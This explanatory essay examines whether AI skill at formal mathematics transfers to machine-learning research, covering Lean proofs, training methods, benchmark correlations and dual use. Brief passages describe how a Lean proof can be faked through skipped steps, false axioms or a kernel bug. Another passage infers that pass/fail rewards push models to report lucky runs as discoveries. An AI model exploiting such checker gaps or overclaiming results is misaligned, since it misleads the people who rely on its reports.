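# Does skill at mathematics carry over to AI research? The evidence and its dual-use implications

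## Formal mathematics, machine-learning research and three kinds of transfer

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and the companies that build these systems are also trying to automate AI research. It is unclear how much skill at mathematics carries over to AI research. The answer matters for forecasting, because AI that does AI research could speed up its own development, and to people who work on AI for theorem proving and want to know what else their work advances. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and described two views. Some observers expect full automation, followed by a rapid acceleration that leaves humans less able to understand and control AI, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

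Two results from autumn 2026 show AI doing well in mathematics and less well in machine-learning research. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Six weeks earlier, Owen and Bye (2026) had reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best machine-learning method invented by recent AI models achieved 15% of the improvement achieved by a human-written paper.

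### Formal proof and what a checker guarantees

Mathematicians ordinarily write informal proofs, in prose and symbols, for a trained reader who can fill in the steps the author skips. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes: let a = 2k and b = 2m; then a + b = 2(k + m), which is even. Formal mathematics leaves nothing to fill in. The author writes in a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a program, the proof assistant, does the checking. In Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the recent AI results, the same argument looks like this:

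```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem and lists its assumptions, the second states the claim, and the third gives the proof, which substitutes the two assumptions and then multiplies out the bracket. If `hb` is deleted from the last line, Lean reports an error because the remaining steps no longer prove the claim.

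Formal proofs can be far longer than the informal proofs they are based on. Claude took 11 days to turn Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. That is about 100,000 lines per printed page. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because Wiles could cite earlier results, while the Lean version had to prove any that were missing from Mathlib, the shared library of nearly two million lines that Lean users build on.

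Nobody reads 13 million lines, so confidence in the proofs depends on the checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small section of Lean's code, the kernel, tests each inference against a few logical axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof and has no bug, the conclusion follows from the axioms. That conclusion may still not be the theorem people cared about, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists ways to go wrong. An author can skip a step with the command `sorry`, or add a false axiom. An author can also define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it, or prove some other complicated statement after calling it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean can reveal skipped steps and false axioms by printing the axioms that a proof used, where only three standard ones should appear. To catch a wrong statement, an expert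 must read it, unless Mathlib's maintainers have already vetted a version.

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a supposed proof of any statement accepted, even a false one (Lean, 2026). A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated flaw in nanoda.

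The checks on Alpöge's proof covered both weak points. The Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran these checkers on an inert export, cut off from any malicious code in the original files, and then certified "both the statement and the proof". unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and the statement matched the one already in Mathlib. The proof is correct, but it does not yet explain, in terms a mathematician can take in, why the hypothesis is true.

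### AI mathematics in December 2026

The Riemann proof came at the end of about three months of such results. On September 8 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier-Stokes problem. In 88 hours, the model proved that the standard equations for moving fluids sometimes "blow up". Scientific American explained that the equations then give a fluid infinite speed at some points. A day later the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow remarked, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), that the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem had appeared the week before and "hardly caused a stir". Fortnow also noticed that mathematicians had begun using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before anyone had written it up in a form that people could follow. Previously they had used it to confirm proofs they already had on paper.

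On October 6 OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems across mathematics, in more than 700 AI-generated papers. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models, according to Hindustan Times (2026). OpenAI had posed 4,000 problems, so the published solutions cover about 9% of them, and it has not said which of the rest the model could not solve. Formal code accompanies 127 of the 372 solutions. The October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed in November and also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Only a month before that proof, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had suggested that humans and AI might solve the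 Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

It is harder to say how much of this the models did alone. Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since college and worked on it alongside Claude, though by Alpöge's account "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues more generally in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that a generic prompt can hide the human expertise behind an AI discovery, which includes choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

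### How models learn from worked examples and from checks

Two training methods recur in the evidence on transfer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate worked examples, such as proofs that people or stronger models wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems itself and receives a reward when its answer passes an automatic check. The check may compare a number with the known answer, test a program, or verify a proof in Lean.

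A common version, GRPO, works on groups of attempts. Suppose the model tries one problem 16 times and succeeds three times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The three successes get weights of about +2.1 and the thirteen failures about −0.5. Training makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less so. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

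*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the human-written paper in Owen and Bye's test, compares the two methods. It rates the signal in supervised fine-tuning as rich, but that signal comes from text the model did not produce. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the model's own attempts, but the signal is weak because a result of only pass or fail does not show which step went wrong.

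Mathematics is unusually well suited to this second method because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, describes in Asterisk how Google DeepMind used this in AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One model translated ordinary proofs into Lean, and Lean filtered out the invalid ones. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it generated easier variants and trained on those.

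### The parts of machine-learning research

A machine-learning research task involves inventing, implementing or testing a method that improves a machine-learning system. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Five broader activities are enough for a comparison with theorem proving: choosing a question, having an idea, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results.

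Formal mathematics and machine-learning research look most alike in the search for ideas. A prover looks for a lemma or construction that makes a proof possible, a researcher looks for a change that improves training, and in both cases nearly all candidates fail. Writing code is only partly similar. A formal proof is code, and a model that can produce millions of consistent lines of Lean has a skill that any large software project needs. But Lean rejects a faulty proof, whereas a faulty training program will often finish running and produce a slightly worse system.

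Experiments in machine learning have no real counterpart in mathematics. Lean returns the same result every time it checks the same file, whereas a training run can occupy costly chips for days and produce a final score that depends partly on chance. Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, and a new method adds half a point on average. The difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of √(2/n) points, so it takes 32 runs of each method for the true gain to be twice the standard error. Few researchers can afford that many runs, so they learn to work with less evidence.

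Choosing a question and interpreting results are even further from proving. The Riemann hypothesis was stated in 1859, and OpenAI's 372 problems had also been posed before anyone tried to solve them with AI. A researcher deciding how to spend next month's computing budget has no such list. There is also no kernel to check an interpretation as there is for a formal proof. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, which is why *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 research tasks, requires an AI agent to show that its improvement holds across settings and scales.

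This division fits what researchers have seen so far. AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a 2026 experiment in which agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but could not tell which hypothesis deserved a week of computing or when an approach was no longer worth pursuing. Models probably lack more than ideas and judgment, though, since in Owen and Bye's test even models that had seen the human paper failed to match its result.

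The parts of research that AI does poorly limit the overall speedup more than their share of the work suggests. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If AI does half of the research a hundred times faster, the research as a whole becomes just under twice as fast. An AI that has mastered only the theorem-like parts of the job would reach this limit early.

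### Three claims about transfer

Transfer is a gain in one kind of task that comes from ability, training or results in another. Discussions of mathematics and AI research often run three claims together:

- (a) Ability: models that are better at mathematics are also better at AI research.
- (b) Training: training a model on mathematics causes it to do better AI research.
- (c) Results: theorems and training methods that come out of mathematical work help to build AI.

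Testing the claim about ability requires scores from many models, each tested on both mathematics and research. The results reported in the autumn do not provide this, because OpenAI solved its 372 problems with an unreleased model, while Owen and Bye tested released ones. Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. Newer models have more computing power and data behind them and tend to improve at most things at once, so both scores could rise without either skill improving the other. A correlation would be enough for a forecaster to treat the Riemann proof as evidence of what the same model could do in a laboratory, but a developer deciding what to train on needs to know whether training one skill improves the other.

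A controlled experiment is the right way to test whether training on mathematics makes a model better at machine-learning research. Researchers would give two copies of the model the same amount of further training, one on mathematics and the other on something else, and then test both on machine-learning research tasks. Without the second copy, any gain might come from the extra training itself rather than from the mathematics. The choice of test matters as much, because a better score on science questions is weak evidence that a model can handle noisy experiments. Marblestone reports that the company Harmonic raised $75 million on the argument that starting from mathematics will produce models that reason better elsewhere, and calls the extent of such transfer an open question.

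Evidence for the claim about results would have to trace a named theorem or method to a system whose developers used it, and show a measured improvement. It would also have to estimate the work's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, because developers might soon have found the same method another way. A theorem proved by a human would count just as much as one proved by a model, since this claim doesn't depend on the model's own skill at research. The Riemann hypothesis itself is a poor candidate because no common training method depends on the distribution of primes. Techniques that developers worked out to train the prover are better candidates. The proofs may contribute less to AI development than their number suggests, because a proof that yields no new technique gives developers little to use. After the Navier-Stokes announcement,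 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, warned that using open problems to test new models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding.

Any of the three kinds of transfer can occur without the others. Scale alone could raise ability in both fields even if mathematical training contributes nothing to research ability. A training method invented for theorem proving could also speed up AI development even if the provers never become competent researchers.

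### Dual use

Only claims (b) and (c) bear on whether people should do theorem-proving work, because such work may be dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. One example is formal verification, which means proving that a program or system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove that the access policies in its permissions system, Cedar, have the security properties they should. A model that writes such proofs could also prove that a faster version of a training program computes exactly what the slow version did, and an AI company could then adopt the faster one without long testing. Whether one considers that second use harmful depends on how dangerous one thinks faster AI development is.

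## Why mathematical skill might carry over to AI research, and why it might not

People who expect skill at mathematics to carry over to AI research have at least four mechanisms in mind. One underlying ability may drive both. Training on proofs may teach habits that help with any long task. The two fields also share a lot of content. Finally, a formal proof is, in a precise sense, a program.

### One underlying ability

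On the day OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result in September 2026, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers guessed in Mint that a model that can do this "will be capable of doing lots of other things". Gowers had not yet read OpenAI's paper, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and did not explain his reasoning. Solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for generations presumably requires general skills, such as keeping a large structure in mind and abandoning a plan that isn't working. Larger models trained on more data get better at these skills, so they would improve at mathematics and research together.

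On this account, the best models at mathematics should also be the best at machine-learning research, even when their developers did nothing special to teach them mathematics. A correlation between benchmark scores would fit this account, but it could also arise because developers happened to work on both skills at once.

An early version of this prediction failed. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person could. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just one more benchmark, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026) Patel agreed that he had been right. Sanderson's explanation is that contestants can train for much of the Olympiad, and that AI solves its geometry problems by brute force.

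Sanderson also suggests judging the harder results that followed by whether a proof connects existing fields or needs a whole new theory. Connecting two fields draws on the models' enormous breadth of knowledge, which is of limited use in most other jobs. Building a new theory is a different kind of work. Mathematicians had to develop the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms before anyone could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Sanderson would be surprised if an AI that could do such work were not useful well beyond mathematics. At the end of July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) judged that even the most impressive AI contributions had applied known techniques. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released that November, is a much stronger result, but mathematicians may need time to work out which kind of proof it is.

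Models are better at some branches of mathematics than others, which counts against the idea of a single ability. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in January 2026 that models made real attempts at combinatorics problems, whereas in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a near match in the literature. Models have since exceeded Litt's estimate of their abilities, but at the time their skill had not carried over even between neighbouring branches of mathematics. Litt did see one obstacle common to all fields, which was that no model could then do a task that takes a person six months. If that is the main limit, progress on long tasks would raise performance in both mathematics and AI research.

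### Habits learned from long proofs

Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, two mathematicians who now work at OpenAI, think that learning mathematics makes models more capable in other fields. In OpenAI's April 2026 podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, Bubeck argued that a hard problem takes days, weeks or sometimes years of consistent thought, and that a single mistake destroys the whole argument, so a model that succeeds must be able to correct itself. He said that OpenAI is "hoping" this ability will generalise, and added that people likewise study mathematics to learn to think logically. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* mentions biology and materials science among the fields the researchers hope will benefit.

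Self-correction can make long arguments much more reliable. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a thousand-step argument comes out entirely right about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power 1,000). If the model also finds and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the figure rises to about 90%. Machine-learning research also involves long chains of steps in which one error can spoil the result. For example, a mistake in how a program loads its data can invalidate weeks of experiments.

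Bubeck also said that OpenAI's training methods are general, that the company does nothing very special for mathematics, and that other sciences should therefore see the same progress. That could be true even if models learned nothing useful from proofs, because developers could make them better at biology, for example, by applying the same methods to it. Progress across the sciences is therefore poor evidence that habits learned from proofs carry over.

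The analogy with human education is open to dispute. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites cognitive neuroscience research which found that learning mathematics improves people's general reasoning. Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, is more doubtful. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Hilton observes that specialised mathematical ability seems to transfer only a little in people, and that transfer is generally considerably worse in machine learning. Hilton allows that current reasoning models may already benefit from some transfer, but expects less of it once models rely on finely tuned intuitions about specialist areas. Both views could be right, since a model might learn to check its work from its first hundred thousand problems and gain almost nothing for AI research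 from the next hundred thousand.

The ability to work on a problem for a long time may also carry over in the opposite direction, from programming to mathematics. Bubeck measures progress in "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can imitate. In April it was somewhere between days and a week, and Bubeck wants weeks or months for an "automated researcher" that works alone. Ryu expected the solution to come from programming. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works for long stretches on large bodies of code by condensing its notes as it goes, and Ryu thought the same technique would let models work on proofs that need more than 50 pages of thought.

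### Shared content

Machine-learning researchers work daily with branches of mathematics such as linear algebra, probability and optimisation. Optimisation, the study of finding the lowest point of a function, is especially relevant because training a neural network means searching for settings that make its error small.

A one-variable example shows what the theory offers. Let the error be λx²/2, a bowl-shaped curve with curvature λ. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves x downhill in proportion to the slope, so each step turns x into (1 − ηλ)x, where η is the learning rate. The method converges if η is between 0 and 2/λ, and diverges if η is larger. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, and the most curved one limits the learning rate for all of them. Suppose the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, and η is 1 divided by the largest. In the flattest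 direction, the distance to the lowest point shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For Nesterov's accelerated method, about which Ryu proved a theorem with ChatGPT's help, it grows only with the square root of that ratio.

One reply to Hilton's post goes much further, suggesting that a superhuman mathematician could help experts develop a theory of why deep learning works, and that researchers could then design networks from principles instead of by brute-force experiment. No complete theory of that kind exists, and practitioners work without one. In 2018 researchers showed that the convergence proof published with Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks, was wrong, but developers kept using Adam because it worked.

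If mathematical skill carries over through shared content, training on optimisation should help with AI research far more than training on number theory. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question within mathematics. The study sorted 2,000 problems by topic (probability or combinatorics) and by approach (finding a quantity that stays constant, or counting the same collection in two ways). For each combination of topic and approach, it fine-tuned five small models on 450 worked solutions at a time, taken from problems that shared either the topic or the approach, but not both. For example, to prepare for probability problems solved by finding a constant quantity, a model was trained either on probability problems solved by counting in two ways or on combinatorics problems solved by finding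 a constant quantity.

Training on problems with the same approach improved accuracy more than training on problems with the same topic, even though problems on the same topic were worded more similarly. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points in the first experiment and was 14.3 points in a second experiment with number theory, geometry and two other approaches. For one model, Qwen3-4B, training on the same topic lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points in the first experiment.

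These results count against the simplest version of the shared-content argument, that familiarity with the topic is enough. They only partly support Bubeck's argument, because double counting is a specific technique and not a general habit like checking one's work. The experiment did not test whether the pattern extends beyond mathematics. If it does, training on proofs will carry over to machine-learning experiments to the extent that both require the same methods. Deriving a learning rate does call for the methods used in proofs, but to decide whether a half-point improvement is real, a model would need statistical practice that theorem proving rarely provides.

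### Proofs as programs

Another argument holds that proving theorems and writing software are logically almost the same activity. It rests on the Curry-Howard correspondence, which the logician Haskell Curry noticed in 1934 and William Howard extended in 1969. Philip Wadler's *Propositions as Types* explains that a statement corresponds to a type, which describes a kind of data. A proof of the statement corresponds to a program of that type, and simplifying the proof corresponds to running the program.

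Wadler's example is the step from "B and A" to "A and B". The proof takes the two halves apart and puts them together in the other order, which is also how a program swaps the members of a pair. In Lean the two look like this:

```lean
theorem swap_proof (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩

def swap_program (α β : Type) (x : α × β) : β × α := ⟨x.2, x.1⟩
```

In the theorem, `h` is a proof that p and q both hold. In the program, `x` is a pair of data items, such as a name and a number. The construction after `:=` is the same in both and swaps the order of the two items.

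Another reply to Hilton concludes from this that a superhuman mathematician would "near-definitionally" also be a superhuman programmer. If so, one might further infer that such a programmer could design better AI.

The first problem is that a type specifies little about what a program does. A program that sorts a list of numbers has the type "list of numbers to list of numbers", but so does a program that always returns an empty list. Lean treats any two proofs of a proposition p as interchangeable, because proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true". Any valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, but a programmer cares a great deal which program of a given type they get.

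To get a useful program from a prover, someone must put everything that matters into the specification. This is easy for sorting, because the output must simply contain the same numbers as the input, in increasing order. For most machine-learning methods, nobody knows how to do it. A researcher wants a training method that produces models that do well on questions nobody has asked yet, and whether they do depends on the data and the world as well as the program. Researchers therefore judge the method by experiment, and there is usually no theorem to prove.

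The argument fails even if the data is fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a hundred learning rates gives the lowest error on a fixed test. One of them provably does, because every finite list of numbers has a smallest member, but that proof does not identify which one. A constructive proof, the kind that fits the correspondence most directly, would have to identify it. The program that corresponds to the obvious constructive proof trains all hundred models and compares them, so the researcher would still have to run the full experiment.

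Mathematical skill might still carry over to code that has a clear specification. Hilton expects AI performance on easy-to-check software tasks to stay close to performance in mathematics, while vaguer work lags behind. One reply argues that this could still matter a lot for AI development, because an AI that was far better than people at everything easy and cheap to check could do many coding tasks and some small-scale research. It estimates that fully automating research engineering would perhaps triple the pace of AI progress, but acknowledges that this would also take some skill at less formal work.

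### Practice without a checker

Practice in mathematics takes few resources, which is often not true of AI research. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes a distinction Gowers drew in August 2026 between finding counterexamples and proving statements. A counterexample is a single object that refutes a general claim, so someone looking for one can keep guessing until a guess works. Gowers added that models can also prove difficult statements. A new training method is like a counterexample in that one success is enough, but testing each guess can take a lot of computing.

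Patel argues in the conversation with Sanderson that current training works well only on tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but models were slow to learn to use websites because shops block anyone who tries to make the same purchase a thousand times. In mathematics and coding, all thousand attempts can start from the same state, so any difference in the results must come from what the model did. When conditions change between attempts, it is much harder to work out which action caused the result.

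AI research is more grindable than running a business, since a developer can restart an experiment from exactly the same conditions. Patel mentions a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up, in which agents edit a short program that trains a language model and keep the edits that make training faster. A thousand five-minute runs take 83 hours on one chip, but a thousand day-long runs on a thousand chips each would take 24 million chip-hours. Models will therefore get most of their practice on small systems, and what they learn there may not hold for large ones.

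They also have to learn from disappointing results. Eric Jang tried a similar loop to build a strong Go program and found, by Patel's account, that the AI was good at running an experiment but bad at abandoning dead ends. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that models struggled to get better at a complex board game with experience, which suggests the same weakness outside research.

Even unlimited experiments would not tell a researcher which idea deserves attention. Sanderson and Patel illustrate this with the proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Abel proved this first, and a few years later Évariste Galois approached the problem in a way that led to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. The academy rejected Galois's manuscripts, which were incomplete, and mathematicians took about a century to agree on the value of his idea. A proof checker would have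 rated Abel's version higher. AI researchers learn sooner whether an idea was good, but they too must commit their computing budget before they know.

Evidence on whether models have this judgement is mixed and quickly goes out of date. In *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?* (2025), four leading models each wrote a short paper with a new derivation and a numerical experiment. The papers were mostly clear and the code worked, but the models showed little ability to choose a promising question. By April 2026, Bubeck was saying that OpenAI's models posed questions good enough for people to consider writing papers about them. Two months later, in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), he still said the models' weakness was understanding why one is doing something.

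Training on checkable answers might even do some harm. A model that trains with Lean can learn to submit an attempt, read the error message and fix the fault, but this habit helps little when a flawed experiment runs to the end without producing an error. Rewarding a model for passing a check also favours guessing. If a pass earns a reward of 1, an attempt with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, while admitting that the evidence is too weak earns nothing. A researcher with that habit would report every lucky run as a discovery. This is an inference from how the rewards work, and developers could offset these effects with other training.

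The severity of the problem depends on how a model learned its mathematics. Sanderson points out that Google DeepMind moved from writing proofs in Lean to writing them in ordinary language the year after AlphaProof. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a verifier to judge informal proofs and a second verifier to check the first one's feedback. Judging an argument without a formal checker is closer to how a researcher judges an experiment. One reply to Hilton suggests that if this technique produces superhuman mathematics, it may also work for software and other tasks that matter more to AI research. Skill at informal proof may therefore be better evidence of research ability than skill at formal proof alone.

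Hilton expected mathematics to run well ahead of most other work, and so far it has. The gap does not refute transfer, because a model could be far better at proofs than at research and still owe some of its research ability to proofs. More specific observations would count against each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Models that are better at mathematics are better at research, whatever their developers trained them on | Among models of similar size and date, mathematics scores do not predict research scores |
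| Habits from long proofs | Training on proofs helps with long research tasks more than the same amount of other training | Copies of a model trained on proofs miss as many of their own errors as copies trained on something else |
| Shared content | Training on optimisation and probability helps more than training on number theory | Training on number theory helps just as much |
| Proofs as programs | Better provers write better code, above all where there is a full specification | Training on formal proofs brings no gain on fully specified programming tasks |
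| Dependence on a checker (works against transfer) | Training on checkable answers makes models worse at interpreting noisy results | Models interpret noisy results at least as well after such training |

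## What benchmark scores show across many models

Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks also do well on most other tests, as one would expect if one underlying ability drives both mathematics and AI research. Scores on very different tests are so closely correlated that researchers speak of a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. It is less clear why this factor exists, or how much of it would remain among models of the same age and size.

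### Finding a common ability in a table of scores

Benchmark scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier ones.

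If two benchmarks are rescaled to have a variance of 1 and have a positive correlation r, the first principal component weights them equally and holds (1 + r)/2 of the total variance. The second component is the difference between them and holds the rest. If r is 0.73, the shares are 86.5% and 13.5%. With K benchmarks that all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, which approaches r as K grows. A large first component is therefore mostly the average correlation in another form, so the two should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

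When every benchmark has a positive weight in the first component, as usually happens, each later component must have some negative weights to be uncorrelated with the first. A negative weight therefore does not show that models trade one skill for another. The important information is which benchmarks have weights of opposite sign.

Small components may be noise. To check, researchers use parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the components larger than those in nearly all the random tables.

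Item response models, which come from educational testing, instead start with a curve for each test. In a common version, the expected score of an AI model with ability θ is c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β))), where β is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the score from guessing. On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 62.5%. If α is 1, a model with ability two units above the difficulty has an expected score of 91%.

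Epoch AI uses logistic curves of this kind in its Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale of ability. The method works well even when scores are missing, because two models that never took the same test can still be compared through the tests each did take. The evidence for a general factor is that scores predicted from the index closely match the actual scores. The existence of the scale is not itself evidence, because the method assumes a single ability from the start.

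### One large component and one small one

In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. Its author, Burnham, kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from the most similar models. Filling them in this way probably makes the scores look somewhat more one-dimensional than they are, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the others.

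The first component held about half of the variance, and its main weights were all positive and fairly even:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.28 |
| WeirdML | Writing programs that learn from unusual data | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Hard mathematics problems | 0.25 |
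| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 0.23 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 |

WeirdML is the closest to machine-learning research of the benchmarks with large weights, and its weight is almost the same as that of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. Scores on both rise with general capability, although the weights do not show how closely the two sets of scores correlate. None of these benchmarks requires a formal proof.

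The next component was only borderline significant. It contrasted agentic tests, in which a model uses software over many steps, with hard mathematics and some visual tests. The Agent Company, a simulated workplace, had a weight of 0.42, and FrontierMath Tier 4 had −0.26. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. If the component is real, a model's lead in hard mathematics would somewhat overstate its lead in research, which also involves long practical work with software. But the component may only reflect what the two companies were working on at the time.

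Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation to measure how similarly two benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So mathematics scores predict how models rank on a coding test almost as well as they predict how models rank on another mathematics test.

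Correlations for individual pairs of benchmarks are less reliable than the overall pattern, because some pairs share only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would still have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). The median correlation is also higher than the component analysis would suggest, since a first component with half the variance corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5. The choice of benchmarks and the treatment of gaps therefore clearly affect the result.

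The technical blog of ADELE, a project that rates models on abilities defined in advance, objects that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. It also argues that it is inconsistent to claim both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their skills are very uneven. The first objection is more serious, because a table full of reasoning tests will produce a component that reflects reasoning, and the result may not extend to running experiments. Uneven skills are easier to explain, since half of the variance lay outside the first component.

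### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of them.

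AI skills have sometimes been narrow and sometimes broad. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at a wide range of language tasks.

The deep and contingent worlds may look alike for years if AI companies keep spending on both mathematics and research. In the deep world, whatever makes a model better at proofs should also make it better at research, whereas in the contingent world a company could spend heavily on proofs without improving the model's research ability.

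Burnham treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained on. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep world. Such a benchmark is hard to find, because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the sample of benchmarks.

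Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) has since added some evidence of this kind. It reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers probably did not train on, and that they rebuild large software packages nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both findings fit the deep world better, but puzzles and code are close to what developers do train on. The article still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question. It mentions one possible cause, the length of text over which a model can reason coherently, which would matter equally for a long proof and a long experiment.

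### Age and size as common causes

Two benchmarks can correlate simply because newer models score higher than older ones on both. Epoch AI warns that this inflates some of its own correlations. For example, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two benchmarks would agree among models of the same age. For benchmarks A and B and release date D, the formula is:

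r(AB given D) = (r(AB) − r(AD) × r(BD)) / √((1 − r(AD)²) × (1 − r(BD)²))

Suppose scores on benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.73, Epoch's median, and each correlates with release date at 0.8, an invented figure. The partial correlation between the scores, controlling for release date, is then (0.73 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.25. One score accounts for 53% of the variance in the other before this adjustment and 6% of the remaining variance after it. The result depends heavily on the invented figure. If both correlations with date were 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.47, and if they were 0.85, it would be 0.03.

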